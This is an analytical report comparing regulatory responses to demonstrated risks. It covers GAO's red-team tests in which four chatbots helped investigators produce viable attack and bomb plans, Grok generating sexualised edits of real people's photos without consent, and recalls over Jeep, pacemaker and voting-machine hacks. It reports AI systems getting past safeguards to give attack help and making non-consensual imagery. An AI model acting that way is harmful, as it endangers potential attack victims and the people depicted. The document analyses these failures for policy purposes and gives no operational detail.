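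This is much better evidence than a transcript that merely looks frightening, because someone who disarms bombs for a living read the instructions. A chatbot can write confident instructions for a bomb that would not go off, and an untrained reader would not know.

The plans still contained mistakes. Investigators found roads in the wrong place on one map and high walls that would have hidden a target from view, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). One proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb platforms were "free of hallucinations", but the wrong date must have come from one of them, because only those two proposed exact dates. He was presumably referring to the device instructions rather than the whole plan.

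GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it assessed only whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. It did not test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience when they put the plans together. A plan that an expert judged viable was therefore partly the investigators' own work.

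GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few tests for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the platforms. If an attempt like GAO's worked only 60 percent of the time, four out of four would still succeed about 13 percent of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13), so the tests can't distinguish a safeguard that usually fails from one that always does. But GAO succeeded at least once on each platform, which was enough to show that a failure was possible.

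### What the four companies answered

None of the companies denied that its chatbot had given investigators the kind of information GAO described. They objected to the method, or to the suggestion that the results still applied.

Anthropic wrote that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. But it said it could not verify the results, and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies on request, but it is unclear whether they included the detail Anthropic wanted. Anthropic also complained that GAO had not tested the four platforms with the same scenario and had no baseline.

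OpenAI welcomed the work but asked GAO to separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators and their other sources. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. OpenAI's request was reasonable, given how the investigators assembled the plans.

OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses. It said that Astra generally refused more often or offered something safer, and that it refused the requests behind three earlier responses that had fallen short of the company's policies. If those three were among the 325, OpenAI was conceding that about 1 percent of those earlier responses had failed. GAO did not check this test independently. The test also shows only how Astra handles old requests, and a real attacker who got a refusal would try something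 else.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's newer ones were better. It also pointed to a policy that forbids users from generating dangerous material, but this is unlikely to deter someone planning a bombing.

SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests. It also said that its moderation varies by account, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is partly reasonable, because subscribers usually leave payment details that the police can trace. But an attacker who can afford a van and bomb materials can also afford a chatbot subscription, and one who expects to die in the attack may not care about being traced.

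Walsh described a meeting with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its representatives said the chatbot had answered about a third harmlessly, refused a third and redirected a third towards something safer. Walsh replied that investigators had still got what they were after. The company was measuring how its product handles requests, while GAO was measuring whether a persistent user could get an attack plan. Both results are useful, but GAO's matters more to a city.

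### Did the chatbots add anything to a web search?

GAO did not measure how much the platforms increased a user's capability. It acknowledged on its summary page that the information "wasn't new", but said the platforms had turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. In the full text, which CBS News quotes, GAO added that many of the specifics are on the internet, but that the platforms could also suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

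The auditors accepted much of the premise Anthropic had relied on in the Fable 5 dispute, that the same information was available elsewhere, but they did not think this made the result harmless. They claimed that the chatbots saved an attacker time and the work of finding the information and combining it.

"Weeks or months" is an informed estimate, because GAO recorded how long each platform took but did not time the same scenario using a search engine. Anthropic objected to the lack of a comparison. GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

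GAO could have run a proper comparison without much difficulty by recruiting several teams with similar experience and giving half of them a chatbot and the other half only a search engine. The bomb squad commander could then have judged all the plans without knowing which team wrote which. If the search teams took 60 hours to produce equally good plans, the chatbots would have saved time. If most of the search teams never produced a workable device, the result would be much more worrying, because chatbots would be enabling attacks by people who would otherwise have failed.

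How much a gain in speed matters is debatable. Someone willing to spend six months preparing an attack may not be put off by three more weeks of reading. But a plan that takes only an afternoon gives relatives, shopkeepers and the police fewer chances to notice something, and gives an angry person less time to give up. There is little public evidence on the size of this effect, and GAO did not try to estimate it.

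An attacker still has to carry out the rest of an attack in the physical world. Walsh himself remarked that a chatbot can't go to the store for you. Homeland Security News Wire argues that a chatbot's refusal is one of several defences, so how serious its failure is depends on how good the others are. In its view, most of the others are unfinished, which makes the failure more serious than it would be in a country where, for instance, the ingredients were hard to buy.

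ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that one AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. These cases show that violent people do ask chatbots for help, but not how much help the gunmen got or whether they would have gone ahead without it.

GAO made no recommendations, because it was examining private products and not the agencies it normally advises. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised an early hearing on AI safety and said she would look into requiring more rigorous testing. Nobody ordered any of the four chatbots offline, even though the administration had stopped Fable 5 in June over help with software flaws. One reason for the difference is that GAO can report to Congress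 but can't restrict a product. Another is that officials in June feared a model with rare abilities, while GAO objected to abilities that every leading chatbot had.

### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok answers questions on the social network X, and xAI owned both in January 2026. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in public replies to alter photographs that other people had posted, most often to show a woman in a bikini or less. Grok usually posted the altered image in the same thread, where the woman and anyone she knew could see it.

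The main problem was a missing safeguard, and the number of pictures is hard to explain any other way. Most users had just asked Grok for them, without using a jailbreak. Musk did suggest in mid-January that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, and said the company would fix such bugs at once.

The best-known figures came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had once sued over its research. On 22 January it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X in that period and scaled up. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it to anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000,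 while the 3 million estimate is much less sensitive to chance.

CCDH's total is more sensitive to definitions. CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones, and it did not examine the requests, so its total includes some pictures that the people in them had wanted. The New York Times, which published its own analysis the same day, estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates are within a factor of two of each other, despite using different methods and periods. Even if only one picture in ten showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be well over 100,000 such pictures in less than two weeks, though some might show the same people.

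On 14 January, before either count appeared, Musk disputed the worst part of this, writing that he was aware of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, "literally zero". CCDH's figure doesn't directly contradict him, because a picture can sexualise a child who is not naked. But a week before Musk's statement, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child abuse, had said that its analysts found topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. That finding is harder to reconcile with his statement. Musk may not have known about every image, but the company was better placed than anyone to search for them.

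### The order of the fixes

X's first response was aimed at users. In early January, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X said it would remove such material and suspend accounts. These measures didn't change Grok itself and relied on punishing people after they had made the pictures, which were already spreading.

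On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. This reduced exposure and made users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make sexualised images. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app and website.

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. This was the first measure directed at the output itself, and it came nearly three weeks after the trend began.

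Reuters reported early in February that nine of its reporters had given the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other after the new limits came in. In a first round, Grok produced sexualised versions in 45 of 55 attempts, in many cases after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. Fewer such pictures were appearing publicly on X, however, so the limits seem to have reduced the number of people humiliated in front of their acquaintances more than they reduced what Grok would do in private.

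### What the regulators did in the first weeks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both without waiting for a count of the images or a study of what other tools could do. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices that month and thought X's replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. It restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February.

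In Britain, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had protected people from illegal content. Under the Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. When X announced its limits on 14 January, Ofcom welcomed them and continued its investigation.

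The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to determine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its network in Europe. Because the proceedings concern the company's conduct, X could be found in breach even if there were fewer pictures than CCDH estimated.

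California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and of non-consensual intimate images.

In early February, the investigations by Ofcom, the Commission and Bonta were all still open. Such cases often take a year or more, so their status then does not indicate how they ended.

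### Proof, speed and the other tools

The Grok pictures were harmful in themselves. A woman who found an altered photograph of herself under her own post had already been harmed, so nobody needed an expert to assess the output or had to consider what a more skilled user might have done. Regulators could count the pictures to see how widespread the harm was. GAO had to argue that a plan could lead to an attack, and each step (whether the user would buy the materials, build the device properly and avoid the police) made the conclusion less certain. But a successful bombing would be far worse than any one picture, so the better-proven harm is not automatically the more serious one.

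The developers' response times are hard to compare. X took until 14 January to restrict the output, by which time two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. That was slow for a change to its own product, and its earlier decision to charge for access suggests that it first hoped to do less. The four companies in GAO's tests did not know they had failed until GAO told them, and by then they had released newer models. All four said their safeguards had improved, but apart from OpenAI's replay, they offered little to show whether the improvements fixed what GAO had found.

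The argument that other tools can do the same came up in both cases, as in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic made a more careful version of it by asking GAO to measure the gain over a baseline, without claiming that the gain was zero. GAO granted that the facts were online but left the measurement to others.

Musk made a looser version of the same argument. When an X user asked why Britain was not looking at other AI platforms, he replied that the government wanted any excuse for censorship, according to the BBC. His complaint of unequal treatment had some basis. Specialised "nudify" apps already existed, and Wired had reported in December that users were also getting bikini pictures from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. But when Reuters tried the requests that Grok had fulfilled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. None of the regulators treated the existence of other tools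 as a reason to leave Grok alone.

They were probably right, because a sexualised picture hurts the person in it even if another program could have made it. Bomb plans and lists of software flaws are different, because they do harm only when someone uses them. If an attacker can get the same list from another model, withdrawing one model protects nobody. The availability of other apps could still have limited what a ban on Grok achieved, but most people who lost access seem unlikely to have switched the same day. Grok was free, was available within the conversation, and published the result to the victim's own followers, which a separate app would not have done.

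## Car and pacemaker hacks that led to recalls without a victim

The Grok pictures had hurt people before any regulator acted, but American regulators have also faced cases in which researchers demonstrated an attack, nobody had reported an injury, and the manufacturer said the danger was small. One such dispute, over Jeeps, lasted a few days in July 2015. Another, over pacemakers, lasted about a year from August 2016. Both led to recalls for software repairs, so owners kept their cars and patients kept their pacemakers.

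### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while a journalist, Andy Greenberg, was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. They worked from home on laptops, and nobody had modified the car. According to MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software*, they blasted the radio, turned on the wipers and washer fluid, and eventually shut off the engine while the car was moving. Wired published the story.

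Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, quickly replied in a blog post. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* quotes the company's claim that there had not been "a single real world incident" of an unauthorised remote hack into one of its vehicles. Fiat Chrysler also said it would tell affected owners about a software upgrade, available online or from a dealer. It had released the upgrade on 16 July, before the story appeared, so it evidently already knew about the flaw. But owners had to choose whether to install it.

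The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, received a written report from the researchers on 20 July. It asked for a safety recall the next day, and Fiat Chrysler filed one on 23 July. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cites a USA Today report that the company was under government pressure. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017), an updated version of the form that FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, sent to NHTSA. Carrier Management (2015) reports that this was about a million more than the company had first identified as needing the upgrade.

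FCA US argued in the same form that the risk was low. The hack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The mobile phone carrier had also closed the long-range route into the cars. That left only short-range wireless, which reaches about 30 metres, in the roughly 3 percent of recalled vehicles (about 42,500) whose owners subscribed to a mobile hot spot.

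The company's point about physical access seems to contradict the demonstration, since Miller and Valasek were at home. Both can be true if they needed their own Jeep to develop the attack but could then use it on other Jeeps remotely. In that case, the company was describing what the first attack required. Later attacks would have taken much less work, because someone with the finished code would not have needed the development time or a Jeep to test on.

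A better argument was that the carrier had blocked the route used in the highway attack. If the block worked, nobody could repeat the attack by the day FCA US filed its recall. In a chronology it gave NHTSA, FCA US complained that the agency had asked for a recall even though the block had removed all known long-range risk. But NHTSA asked on 21 July, when the route was apparently still open. By the company's own dates, the carrier finished testing the block in a single market on 22 July and extended it nationwide on 23 July. The block also left the flaw in the cars and relied on another company to keep the route closed.

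### A recall without a defect

FCA US wrote in its *Statement* that "no defect has been found" and that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". It was more careful in its form for NHTSA, writing that it had "not made a determination" that the vulnerability was a defect under federal law, but would carry out a recall to protect its customers.

FCA US, however, began its *Important Safety Recall* letter to owners of certain 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokees by saying that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". This is probably standard wording for recall letters, so I wouldn't call it a confession.

 

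The letter also stated, more plainly than the press statement, that an intruder could have distracted the driver and caused a crash without warning. NHTSA got the repair and the notice to owners that it wanted, and the company never had to agree publicly on what to call the problem.

NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, said the recall set "an important precedent" for how the agency and the industry would respond to such vulnerabilities, according to Carrier Management. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had repaired 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6 percent, by July 2017. The share had been about 75 percent in April 2016. Nobody can know how many owners would have installed the optional upgrade, but the recall required the company to write to all of them and report its progress every quarter.

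NHTSA also opened its own check of the recall. The summary of that check lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. The only entry is a 1 in the row marked "Other", which counts the researchers' demonstration.

### What counts as a defect before anyone crashes

NHTSA could act on a single demonstration because of how it reads the law. A recall requires a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA (2016) explained both requirements in draft guidance for manufacturers that April, nine months after the Jeep recall.

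Regulators often prove a defect by counting failures. If one model's steering fails more often than its competitors', the steering probably has a defect, even if no engineer can identify it. NHTSA holds that it needs the count only when the cause is unknown. In its view, if engineers know what causes a hazard in software, the software is defective even if it has never failed on the road.

This reasoning suits a hack. A weak steering part breaks in some cars and lasts for years in others, so someone has to count the failures. The flaw in the Jeep's radio was in software that the recalled cars shared, so one working attack was good evidence about all of them. The recall form, apparently designed for mechanical parts, has a box for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. FCA US entered 1 percent, an odd figure for shared software.

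For the second part of the test, which concerns future harm, NHTSA relies on a 1977 federal appeals court decision about carburettors that could set engines on fire. The court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries could be unreasonable when the hazard was so dangerous. Some defects, including those that cause loss of vehicle control, qualify as unreasonable risks however few accidents they are likely to cause.

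The carburettor case still rested on the assumption that some fires would happen. Nobody can predict attacks from a failure rate, because a hacker chooses whether to attack. NHTSA's April draft therefore listed five factors for estimating the probability of an attack. The last column of the table applies them to the Jeep, although NHTSA did not do so itself.

| Factor | NHTSA's examples | The Jeep in July 2015 |
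|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | Less than a day, three months, more than six months | At least several days, since an upgrade was ready on 16 July |
| Expertise needed | A layman or an expert | An expert, at least for the first attack |
| Knowledge of the system | Public or restricted | Two outsiders had worked out enough |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or very narrow | Wide until the carrier closed the long-range route |
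| Equipment needed | Standard or highly specialised | Laptops |

The expertise factor supports the company's position, while the window and equipment factors support NHTSA's. The first factor, elapsed time, could support either. Six months without an attack may mean that nobody wants to carry one out, but it may also have given attackers time to prepare. NHTSA did not explain which way it would count the time.

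The draft suggested that a good score would probably not prevent a recall. NHTSA wrote that attempts by hackers to exploit vulnerabilities are foreseeable even before there is evidence of an attack, and that a low frequency may matter less when the harm is substantial. Remote access to the brakes, steering or acceleration could be enough for a recall.

The five factors never became final guidance. After commenters asked for more review of software and cybersecurity, NHTSA (2016) limited the September version to automated safety technology, such as self-driving systems, and left cybersecurity for later guidance. It kept the principle that a known cause is enough, and added that cybersecurity was still within its authority. The factors are good evidence of how the agency was thinking after the Jeep recall, but neither version had the force of law, so manufacturers could not treat them as a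 settled test. NHTSA also did not treat every weakness criminals could use as a defect, and it later declined to seek a recall of cars that were easy to steal.

None of the factors covers capability gain, the main measure in the jailbreak scales. That makes sense for a car, because a flaw in another manufacturer's car would not let an attacker control this one's brakes or engine.

### The short seller's report

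The pacemaker dispute began with companies that stood to make money from it. In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital and the security company MedSec reported that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were vulnerable to hacking, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA to patients with St. Jude pacemakers*. Muddy Waters is a short seller, so it profits when a company's share price falls. NetSec.news' *Final Cybersecurity Guidance on Medical Devices Issued by FDA* describes the firm's claims that some of the devices lacked even basic protections and that hackers could make them malfunction.

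St. Jude denied the allegations, according to NetSec.news, and sued for defamation in Minnesota. It also had a financial interest, since it sold the devices and Abbott bought the company a few months later. A doctor reading both sides' statements that autumn had no disinterested account to rely on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acted on St. Jude's cardiac implants in two stages. On 9 January 2017 it confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter, a home unit that communicates with the implant by radio (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). The agency had reviewed St. Jude's software patch.

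The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), dated 29 August, confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could access a patient's pacemaker and change its commands to drain the battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The FDA counted 465,000 affected implants in the United States and knew of no patient who had been harmed.

ICS-CERT, a US government team that handled flaws in industrial and medical equipment, published the technical details in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). It credited MedSec with finding the flaws and judged that an attacker would need to be highly skilled and near the patient. It noted that people had demonstrated the attack in public, but that the code was not available.

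Muddy Waters was right that the devices had flaws that could hurt patients, even though it had a financial interest in saying so. But an attacker would have needed skill and proximity to exploit them, which suggests the danger was less serious than Muddy Waters made it out to be. St. Jude could have argued this without denying the allegations.

### The risk of the repair

The fix was an update to the pacemaker's firmware, the software built into the device. After the update, any equipment that tried to communicate with the pacemaker had to show it was authorised. A doctor had to install the update in person, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

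A failed update could hurt a patient as well. The FDA published the rates of malfunction that St. Jude had seen in earlier firmware updates:

- In 0.161 percent of updates, the device went back to its old firmware because the update was incomplete.
- In 0.023 percent, it lost its programmed settings.
- In 0.003 percent, it stopped working completely.

St. Jude had no reports of lost diagnostic data, which the FDA listed as a fourth possibility. At these rates, if all 465,000 patients had received the update, about 750 devices would have gone back to the old firmware, 107 would have lost their settings and 14 would have stopped working.

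If a dead pacemaker is as bad for the patient as an attack, the update is worth having only if the patient's chance of an attack over the life of the device is above 3 in 100,000. There were no known attacks from which to estimate that chance. Treating the two as equally bad somewhat overstates the harm of a failed update, because doctors are nearby when a device fails in a clinic. ICS-CERT and the FDA both suggested that patients who depend on their pacemakers should have the update where staff could provide temporary pacing.

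The FDA left the decision about the pacemaker update to patients and their doctors, who were to discuss it at the next regular visit. That timing suggests the agency did not think an attack was imminent. Many patients seem to have put the update off. Unlike the pacemaker patients, Fable 5's customers had no figures on the drawbacks of the fix, which in their case were the false alarms that its new classifier caused.

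The FDA and Abbott both advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. The FDA gave no reason in its August notice. The closest it came to giving one was in January, when it concluded that the cybersecurity risks did not outweigh the devices' health benefits, according to Healio's *FDA* (2017). Both probably also considered that replacing a working pacemaker means surgery, and that most people who have one cannot safely go without it.

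RAPS reports that Abbott extended the firmware upgrade to 11 families of implantable defibrillators in April 2018. This was about 20 months after Muddy Waters published its claims.

### Exploitability and severity

In December 2016, while the dispute was still going on, the FDA published a method for such cases in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding and is meant for manufacturers, who make the first assessment.

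The manufacturer starts by assessing exploitability, or how easily someone could use the flaw. The FDA acknowledges that the probability of an attack is often very hard to estimate. One traditional approach is to assume that an attack is certain, so that the result depends only on severity. The FDA accepts this but prefers a scoring tool such as CVSS, a scale for rating software flaws.

The manufacturer then rates how badly an attack could hurt a patient. The FDA suggests five levels, from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). A flaw that could make an insulin pump give the wrong dose is far more dangerous than an equally exploitable flaw that could make a thermometer give a false reading.

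The two ratings form the axes of a grid. The risk is controlled, meaning acceptable, if a flaw is hard to exploit and would do little harm, and uncontrolled if the flaw is easy to exploit and could kill. Cases in between may be unclear, but the FDA still wants the manufacturer to choose one of the two labels, because the manufacturer's duties depend on the choice.

If the risk is controlled, a repair is a routine update, and the manufacturer generally need not report it as a correction. If it is uncontrolled, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk and report the flaw. The FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting duty, however, when four conditions are met:

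1. The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious harm from the flaw.
2. It tells customers about the flaw and plans a remedy within 30 days of learning of it.
3. It distributes a fix within 60 days.
4. It belongs to an organisation that shares information about such threats.

The absence of victims therefore affects the paperwork, but an uncontrolled risk is still unacceptable. A manufacturer that leaves one in place may face enforcement even if nobody has attacked a patient.

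In two of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer learns that its device has an open, unused communication port. The risk is controlled in the first example because another feature stops anyone from loading unauthorised firmware remotely, and uncontrolled in the second because the device has no such feature. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it argued that getting past one of Fable 5's safeguards did not get a user past the others. A device manufacturer can check whether the second barrier holds, and in the FDA's examples it has done so before classifying the risk.

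The pacemaker flaws show what the method covers. The table's last column is an estimate based on the FDA's definitions, because neither agency published a grid for these devices.

| Flaw | What a nearby attacker could do | CVSS score | Severity for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication | Send unauthorised commands | 7.5 | Up to catastrophic |
| No limit on wake-up signals | Drain the battery | 5.3 | Serious or worse, depending on how soon someone notices |
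| Unencrypted data, in two older models | Read patient information | 3.1 | None, because the FDA does not count loss of privacy as patient harm |

ICS-CERT gave all three flaws the same ratings for how hard they are to exploit. The attacker has to be close by and the attack is complex, but it needs no password and no action by the patient. The flaws' CVSS scores differ only because the damage differs. A manufacturer that used the full CVSS score for exploitability and then rated severity separately would count the damage twice. The FDA advises care in weighting the factors, but its own list of exploitability factors includes the CVSS impact metrics.

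The FDA did not say publicly whether it considered the pacemakers' risk controlled or uncontrolled. It presumably considered it uncontrolled, because it called the firmware update a recall, and its guidance generally doesn't treat fixes for controlled risks as recalls. The guidance includes a very similar example, in which an unauthorised user can reprogram a pacemaker or defibrillator. Nobody is known to have done it and exploitability is only moderate, but the risk is still uncontrolled because the patient could die. The manufacturer in the example sends out a patch within 60 days, whereas St. Jude and Abbott took about a year.

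The 2016 guidance is still in use. The copy on the FDA's website now opens with a note referring manufacturers to a revised quality management rule that took effect on 2 February 2026, but the method is the same. The FDA also issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) in February 2026, which covers how to design secure devices and what to submit before selling them. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes it as a supplement to the guidance for devices already on the market.

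### What ended the two disputes

In each case, someone other than the manufacturer had checked the claim. For the Jeep, the check was mostly the researchers' demonstration. NHTSA asked for a recall only a day after receiving their report, and examined the recall afterwards. The demonstration was enough because Fiat Chrysler accepted that the attack worked and disputed only how likely it was. St. Jude denied Muddy Waters' allegations, so the FDA's confirmation mattered much more. According to ICS-CERT, an outside security firm also verified that the new firmware addressed the flaws.

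A repair already existed when the regulators acted. Fiat Chrysler had released its upgrade five days before NHTSA asked for a recall, and the FDA announced the pacemaker flaws together with the firmware that fixed them. Neither agency had to choose between leaving a dangerous product in use and withdrawing it. Lutnick had no accepted repair for Fable 5 when he sent his letter. But waiting for a repair can also leave people at risk. Pacemaker patients spent a year with a weakness that Muddy Waters had already publicised.

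The manufacturers also did not have to admit fault. Fiat Chrysler repaired 1.4 million vehicles while maintaining that they had no defect. The FDA called the pacemaker update a corrective action, and its notice contains no judgement on St. Jude's earlier denial or on the lawsuit. In the talks over Fable 5, some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch better, which added another point of disagreement.

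Both agencies were dealing with flaws whose effects are easier to predict than a jailbreak's. Engineers who understood the flaw in the Jeep's radio could work out what an intruder could control, and the answer applied to other cars with the same software. Nobody could work out in the same way what else Amazon's jailbreak would have made Fable 5 do.

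## Voting machines and the question of who can reach the weakness

Fiat Chrysler argued that its Jeeps were a low risk partly because few people could reach the flaw. Georgia election officials have argued similarly about the state's voting machines. After researchers broke into one of the machines in a laboratory, the officials replied that locks, seals and poll workers would stop anyone from doing it in a real election. In terms of NHTSA's draft factors for cars, they were claiming that the window of opportunity was very narrow.

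### What the researchers found

In 2019, Georgia bought the ImageCast X, a tablet computer with a printer, from Dominion Voting Systems (now Liberty Vote). The voter chooses candidates on the screen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that lists the choices in small text and repeats them in a QR code. Scanners count only the QR code, which voters can't read. Most states keep such machines for the few voters who need help marking a ballot, but Georgia uses them for nearly everyone who votes in person.

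Voters and activists had been suing Georgia over its election technology since 2017, in a case called Curling v. Raffensperger. Brad Raffensperger is the secretary of state, whose office runs elections. In September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs test a machine, and the plaintiffs hired two computer scientists, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University. Halderman later wrote that they spent about 12 person-weeks on the work and found vulnerabilities in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach. They filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021, and the court released it, with a few redactions, in June 2023.

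The worst flaw was in the way the machine loads election files. Before each election, county workers prepare these files on a central computer, the election management system, and copy them to every machine. Someone who altered the files could put malicious software on all the machines in a county without touching any of them. For other attacks, the attacker needed a few moments alone with a single machine.

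Malicious software could change the QR code alone or both the QR code and the text. An audit that reads the text could catch a change to the QR code alone. If both are wrong in the same way, every record of the vote is wrong, and only the voter can notice. Halderman and his students ran a mock election on machines they had rigged to change one vote on every printout, and about 6 percent of the voters reported it. Real voters may be no more careful. University of Georgia researchers who watched people vote in November 2020 found that 51 percent barely glanced at their ballots, even when poll workers prompted them.

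### What CISA advised

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed the findings and published an advisory on 3 June 2022. The advisory, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, lists nine vulnerabilities and says they "present risks that should be mitigated as soon as possible". It also says CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in any election.

An attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the election management system, or a way to alter files before workers loaded them. CISA recommended 13 measures, including Dominion's software updates, tamper-evident seals, records of who had handled each machine, and audits of the readable text. CISA said officials could prevent or detect an attack by applying these measures diligently, and that many places already did much of this.

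Federal certification offered little further reassurance. The commission that certifies voting systems warned in a notice (EAC, 2022) that other manufacturers' equipment might have similar undiscovered flaws. According to Halderman, the commission also said that none of the reported flaws violated its certification requirements.

### MITRE's argument, premise by premise

Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, to review the researchers' claims. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) considered six attacks and judged all of them "operationally infeasible" as ways to change the outcome of a Georgia election. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

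1. The attacks work in a laboratory, where the researchers had unlimited access, manuals and passcodes.
2. In a real election, an attacker would have to handle the equipment or software, or feed extra ballots into a scanner.
3. Georgia's rules on storage, seals and supervision prevent this.
4. Five of the six attacks affect one machine or one precinct at a time, which is too few votes to matter.
5. The sixth, through the election files, could affect a whole county, but it requires software, an encryption key and a central computer that officials protect.
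6. An audit of the text would reveal altered QR codes, and a comparison with the number of voters who checked in would reveal extra ballots.

MITRE took the first premise on trust, because it had neither a machine nor the researchers' attack code.

The fourth premise is strong for a statewide race. Georgians cast about 5 million votes for president in 2020, and a candidate can request a recount if the margin is 0.5 percent or less, which is about 25,000 votes. To turn a tie into a lead of that size, an attacker would have to switch 12,500 votes. MITRE assumed that each machine prints 225 ballots, so an attacker who switched only one ballot in ten to avoid attention would have to tamper with more than 550 machines. But in a council race decided by 40 votes, an attacker could change the result by switching 21 votes on one machine.

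The sixth premise depends on how much the state audits. When Halderman and Springall wrote their report, Georgia required this kind of audit for only one contest every two years. The premise is also incomplete, because MITRE said it did not have enough information to assess an attack that changed both the QR code and the text. Its verdict of "infeasible" therefore does not cover that attack, which audits can't catch.

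Premises 3 and 5 are about access, and a footnote on the summary page says that the assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. An appendix lists the controls that MITRE assumed and documents each one, mostly by citing state laws, election board rules and checklists. MITRE adapted the list from CISA's recommendations to election officials and assumed that officials were following them.

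### Coffee County

The controls had already failed in at least one county by the time MITRE wrote. In early 2021, election insiders in Coffee County repeatedly let outsiders use the election management system and voting equipment over a period of weeks. The outsiders, technicians hired by allies of Donald Trump, copied the state's election software, according to Groves's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (2026). WTOP News' *Georgia was going to dump voting machines that Trump hates* (2026) reports that the code has since appeared online. Halderman quotes a memo in which the county's next election director described a storage room with a leaking roof and an unlocked door to the outside.

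MITRE had rated the software as highly difficult to obtain, and said that getting it might be hard without an insider or an intruder. In Coffee County, insiders gave outsiders access to it. Because machines across the state ran the same software, one county's failure removed this obstacle in all 159 counties. Someone with the stolen code would still have to get at the central computer, or at many machines, in each county they wanted to affect.

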